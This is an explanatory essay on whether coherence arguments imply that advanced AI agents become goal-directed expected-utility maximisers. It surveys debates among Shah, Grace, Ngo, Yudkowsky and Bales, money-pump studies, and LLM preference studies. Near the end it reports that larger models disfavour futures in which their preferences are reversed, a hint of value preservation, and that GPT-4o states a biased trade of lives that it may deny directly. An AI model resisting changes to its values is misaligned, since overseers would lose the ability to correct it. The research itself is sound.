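Shah's twitching robot shows that any behaviour fits some utility function, so coherence arguments alone can't rule any behaviour out. Grace replies that these arguments can still make some behaviour more likely. Whether an agent is inconsistent depends on its preferences as well as its behaviour. She imagines two couples in parked cars. The first couple is happy to stay and talk, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The couples look the same from outside, but we expect the second to settle their argument eventually and drive off. Similarly, a robot that twitches because of conflicting urges may stop if it can notice the conflict and change itself.

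Grace describes three ways agents might become more coherent: they may reform themselves, their makers may reform them, or more coherent agents may beat them in competition. She expects a reformed agent to want roughly what it wanted before. If it was indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate such as 12. It is much less likely to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will also waste less, like a company that stops replacing its chief executive and reversing its plans. Grace therefore thinks that becoming more coherent usually makes an agent better at pursuing ordinary goals, which is a reason to worry if those goals conflict with ours.

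Shah accepted much of this when he discussed it with Grace. He agreed that an agent with weak or conflicting goals has some reason to become one with stronger goals, though he didn't know how strong the effect would be. But he denies that an intelligent system must have goals at all.

Grace doesn't claim that the force is strong either. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still make the Allais choices. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the main author, gives four conditions that have to hold, roughly, before an agent will reform itself:

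- It can detect the inconsistency.
- It has a realistic chance of losing enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possible loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

The third condition is less trivial than it looks. Suppose an agent values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. By its own valuations, $1 is as good as $2. It could conclude that one of the valuations is wrong, or that losing a dollar doesn't matter. Almost everyone would draw the first conclusion, but the inconsistency alone doesn't favour it, and we can't assume that an unfamiliar machine would reason as we do.

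### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Grace had missed a more basic problem, which is that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected-utility maximiser. If we define preferences by behaviour, Shah's construction shows that every agent is one. Grace appeals to internal features instead, but Ngo objected that she doesn't describe them, and that when she comes closest to defining a preference, she falls back on what the agent tends to do.

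Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when the points run out. He said we could prove theorems about health points, for instance that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but he argued that such theorems wouldn't help a doctor design an artificial liver. Someone replied that a proof that the best way to do triage uses health points would be a great advance in medicine, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a system could be useful for deciding whom to treat first, and likened this to the use of utilities in economics. He still thought it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how a liver works.

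This objection is strongest against detailed predictions about how an advanced machine will think. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's narrower prediction about waste, because we can often recognise waste without a full theory of preferences. The taxi passenger can tell us that she only wanted to get somewhere nicer, but it may be much harder to find out whether a machine minds having gone in a circle.

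### Asking for a prediction

In a written discussion in 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated what evidence supports applying expected utility to minds in general. Ngo asked whether the theory's predictive successes in economics were important evidence, or whether it had other successes. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Evolution shaped people to survive on the savanna, but they also went to the moon. He thinks they could do this because the structure behind their behaviour is simple, and simple structures carry over to new problems. In his view, people want some things more than others, consider some results more likely than others, and combine these preferences and likelihoods when they choose.

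Ngo again asked for successful *predictions*. Yudkowsky predicted that people will prefer to do things that are likely to get them what they want most, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. Ngo thought this was too easy because we already knew it, and people often overrate a theory that fits what they already know. He also thought a deep theory should have applications that nobody expected. For example, probability theory led to the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve.

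Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as those for deciding when to stop searching, but he thought this would be an easy victory and irrelevant to whether such structures will appear in advanced AI. He compared Ngo's demand to dismissing evolutionary psychology because its most obvious prediction, that people enjoy sex, is common sense. He added that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, so we have to rely on theories that explain what we have already seen. Ngo replied that having so few examples made it more worrying that the theory hadn't successfully predicted anything about them.

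Ngo is right that explaining the moon landing afterwards is weak evidence for expected-utility theory, because almost any theory of intelligence allows for people who plan ahead. Yudkowsky admitted that his confidence was limited. He said that if the theory were as well established as thermodynamics, he would tell people they couldn't build the machine they had in mind.

Yudkowsky's other argument, on Arbital, is that no other theory of decision has "comparable support from so many families of differently phrased coherence constraints". When several sets of axioms lead to the same theory, the theory is less likely to be an accident of how one set was worded. But the main representation theorems all assume completeness, so their agreement is no evidence for it.

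A reader of the exchange supplied the sort of prediction Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn one substance into another and back. The reader predicted that at any given time we can assign values to energy and to each substance so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose turning A into B releases one unit of energy and turning B back into A uses three. If the cell runs both reactions, A must be worth at most B plus one unit of energy and at least B plus three units. That is impossible if energy has any value, so the cell should suppress at least one of the reactions.

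The reader hadn't seen any experiments on this, and expected exceptions where a cell uses energy for some other purpose, such as responding quickly to changes. Another reader worried that such exceptions could be used to explain away any failed prediction. The first reader replied that biologists should then be able to find the other purpose, and that finding none would count heavily against the theory. This makes the prediction testable, but a success would mainly support the claim that selection removes waste, and wouldn't show that a language model will do the same by reflecting on its preferences.

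### What the pressure acts on

Even if agents are under strong pressure to stop wasting money, they won't necessarily become expected-utility maximisers, because there may be several ways to stop the waste. In an example of Grace's, a program called Assistant-Bot buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for less than it first had for $5. It seems to value morning access at more than $2 when adding it and at less than $1 when giving it up.

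| How it might fix the problem | What it does when it gets the same offers again |
|---|---|
| Value mornings at less than $1 | Refuses the upgrade and pays $5 |
| Value mornings at more than $2 | Takes the upgrade, refuses the discount and pays $7 |
| Keep both valuations, but never accept a deal that is worse than one it gave up | Takes the upgrade, refuses the discount and pays $7 |

The last two repairs look the same here, but they lead to different choices elsewhere. If the program starts with the $7 membership and has never had the $5 one, the third repair lets it accept the discount and the second doesn't. The third repair stops this particular loss but leaves the inconsistent valuations in place, and an agent that has such an easy fix has less reason to make a more thorough one.

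The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI systems will find it worthwhile to become completely coherent. To exploit an inconsistent agent, someone has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right things to offer. For example, only someone who has a rare mineral to trade can exploit an agent's circular preferences about it. Coherence also gives little protection against people who mean harm, since they can still lie to a perfect expected-utility maximiser, threaten it, or profit from knowing more than it does about the stock market.

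Becoming coherent has drawbacks besides the computation it takes. The effort could go into something more useful, such as learning about finance. And if an AI system designs its own successor, it may not want the successor to be coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor has to lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original system would see as paying to make things worse.

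Bales also points to company boards. Suppose three directors rank three plans like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences. On a board of three, two members might prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Many company boards still decide by majority vote, even though companies face fierce competition. Bales treats this as suggestive rather than decisive. Such cycles may be rare, or voting may have advantages that outweigh the losses. Either way, competition hasn't forced these boards to adopt a procedure that is always consistent.

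It isn't obvious that more intelligence makes an agent more coherent, either. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. An agent that notices more differences between outcomes can have more preferences, and so more to keep consistent.

According to Bales, nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. The closest example is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and would also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny. Pressure to avoid sure losses therefore doesn't push agents towards continuity.

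Bales concludes that concern about exploitation might make AI systems more like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet. This is close to Yudkowsky's position, since he and Bales both expect advanced agents to fix the mistakes that matter. They differ mainly about how many mistakes matter, and nobody has measured that for advanced AI.

### Markets that protect inconsistent agents

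Competition between dealers can even remove the pressure towards coherence. Suppose a woman prefers $1,200 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, but after a year she would rather have $1,000 immediately than $1,200 a month later. If only one dealer will trade with her, he can charge her a fee now to switch to the later payment and another next year to switch back.

The economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv showed in 2007 that competitive markets protect people like her. Consumers in their model may be inconsistent over time and badly wrong about what they will do later. But in equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, because everyone trades at the same market prices. When the woman changes her mind, she can sell her claim to $1,200 for whatever it is worth that day, perhaps $1,190, because a dealer who offered less would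 lose her business to a rival.

Where Laibson and Yariv's theorem applies, competition protects a consumer who doesn't maximise anything consistently. She loses no money through a cycle of trades, so she has no such loss to learn from. Friedman, by contrast, expected competition to eliminate firms that don't maximise profit. The consumer may still make choices that she regrets, and Laibson and Yariv point out that the result can be inefficient. Real markets also have fees and sellers with little competition, so the theorem doesn't always apply.

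### Money pumps in the supermarket

In 2011 the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed measuring inconsistency by the amount of money that someone could extract from it. Suppose a shopper buys these baskets in two different weeks:

| | Price of apples | Price of pears | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 6 apples, 3 pears | $15 | $12 |
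| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 3 apples, 6 pears | $15 | $12 |

Each week she chose the basket that cost $3 more, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other. If the prices kept alternating and the fruit didn't rot, a trader could buy each basket when it costs $12 and sell it to her for $15 in the week when she wants it. He would make $6 for every $30 she spends, so her money-pump index is 20%.

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied this measure to two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. About 80% of the households were inconsistent at least once, but the amount a trader could have extracted was usually small, averaging about 6% of the spending involved. The researchers concluded that most violations weren't severe.

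Even 6% overstates what the households were losing, because no trader was exploiting their inconsistency. To do that, a trader would have had to know what each family was going to buy and store the food until they wanted it. Some families may also have been consistent and bought differently one week because they had guests. The study didn't involve any gambles, so it tests whether purchases fit *some* utility function, not whether people maximise expected utility. Still, the families had little to gain by becoming consistent, which may help explain why ordinary inconsistency can last so long.

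### What language models say they prefer

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions, which makes it easier to check whether its answers fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders, then fitted a utility function to the results. In their formula, the probability that the model prefers x to y is

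P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ is how much its utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0.4, and both have a σ of 0.5, the model should choose x about 80% of the time.

Utility functions of this kind predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the groups of three outcomes tested. Random answers would be circular 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about three outcomes are circular. This is good evidence that a larger model's answers come from something like a single ranking.

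The evidence about completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a rough measure, and larger models did give more definite answers. But an indecisive model may simply be indifferent, and distinguishing indifference from a preferential gap would take a test like the one with the sweetened egg. Because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, a model that always answers "A" would also look indecisive, so some of the increase in decisiveness might come from larger models being less sensitive to order.

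Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. The same was true when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, as with "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028". This fits expected-utility theory, though a coherent agent could fail the test. The researchers inferred utilities from how reliably a model chose one outcome over another, and the theory doesn't require these to match utilities inferred from the model's choices among gambles.

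Other results fit the theory less well. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted the choices of larger models better. If a model applied the same curve afresh on each date, it would change its mind like the woman with the $1,200. GPT-4o's answers also implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but according to Mazeika and colleagues the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. So a model's answers to one kind of question can be consistent with each other but conflict with its answers to another kind.

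In a 2025 study of the cultural values that language models express, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that the models' apparent preferences changed a great deal with the format of the question. A utility function fitted to answers in one format may therefore not fit answers in another. This makes it harder to treat the fitted numbers as a model's settled values, though it doesn't refute the finding that larger models are more consistent within a single format.

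These are all stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to studying decisions by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. But they only had to name a painting, and their answer had no consequences.

It is also unclear why larger models are more consistent. The tendency claim predicts this result, but the models weren't losing anything when they gave inconsistent answers. Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest may come from training on much of the same text. If so, the models may have learned a consistent ranking by imitating people, without any pressure to avoid losses. We could test the tendency claim more directly by letting a model trade in a circle, showing it what it had lost, and seeing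 which of its preferences changed, if any.

Larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This suggests that a model might prefer to keep its current preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues caution that it doesn't mean present models actively resist having their values changed. An agent that wants to keep its preferences has a reason to repair incoherence in the way that changes them least, which may be a patch.

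### Inconsistent performance in tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that language models fail more incoherently the longer they reason or act, and that larger models are sometimes more incoherent than smaller ones. However, "incoherent" here has nothing to do with the axioms. The researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the part due to its average answer being wrong, and variance is the part due to its answers differing from one attempt to the next. Their measure is

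error-incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance).

In the coding tasks, a model had to fix faults in real software, and the researchers checked its work with a set of automatic tests. A few simple cases with two tests show what the measure picks up:

| How often the model passes each test | Average score | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes one, never passes the other | 50% | 0% |
| Passes each half the time | 50% | 50% |
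| Passes each 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |

The model in the first row makes the same mistake every time, so its errors are perfectly coherent. The model in the last row is much better at the job, but its few errors are unpredictable. A model with a high score on this measure may therefore still be good at pursuing a goal, and one with a low score may still have circular preferences.

Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same task. On science questions and coding tasks, attempts with more reasoning or more actions than usual had markedly higher error-incoherence, although their average scores were similar. The finding about long reasoning therefore doesn't come only from harder questions needing more thought. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, so newer systems may behave differently.

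Model size had mixed effects on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall on general-knowledge questions. Their errors were more coherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

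The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against the view that greater capability automatically makes behaviour reliable. It is weaker evidence about whether AI systems will have wrong goals, because the researchers chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that the models' training goals fitted those tasks well. They expect consistent errors to dominate when developers have trained a system towards the wrong goal.

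The coding tasks measure behaviour, unlike the questions about parrots and paintings. But a model that writes different code on each attempt isn't necessarily violating an axiom. It may have the same preferences every time but act on them unreliably, much like the people in Hey and Orme's experiment whose choices fitted expected utility plus noise.

Unreliability of this kind is sometimes easy to repair. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over several attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, averaging eight attempts cuts error-incoherence from 75% to about 27%. An agent that answers questions can do this whenever it has time, but an agent usually can't after it has sent an email or deleted a file.
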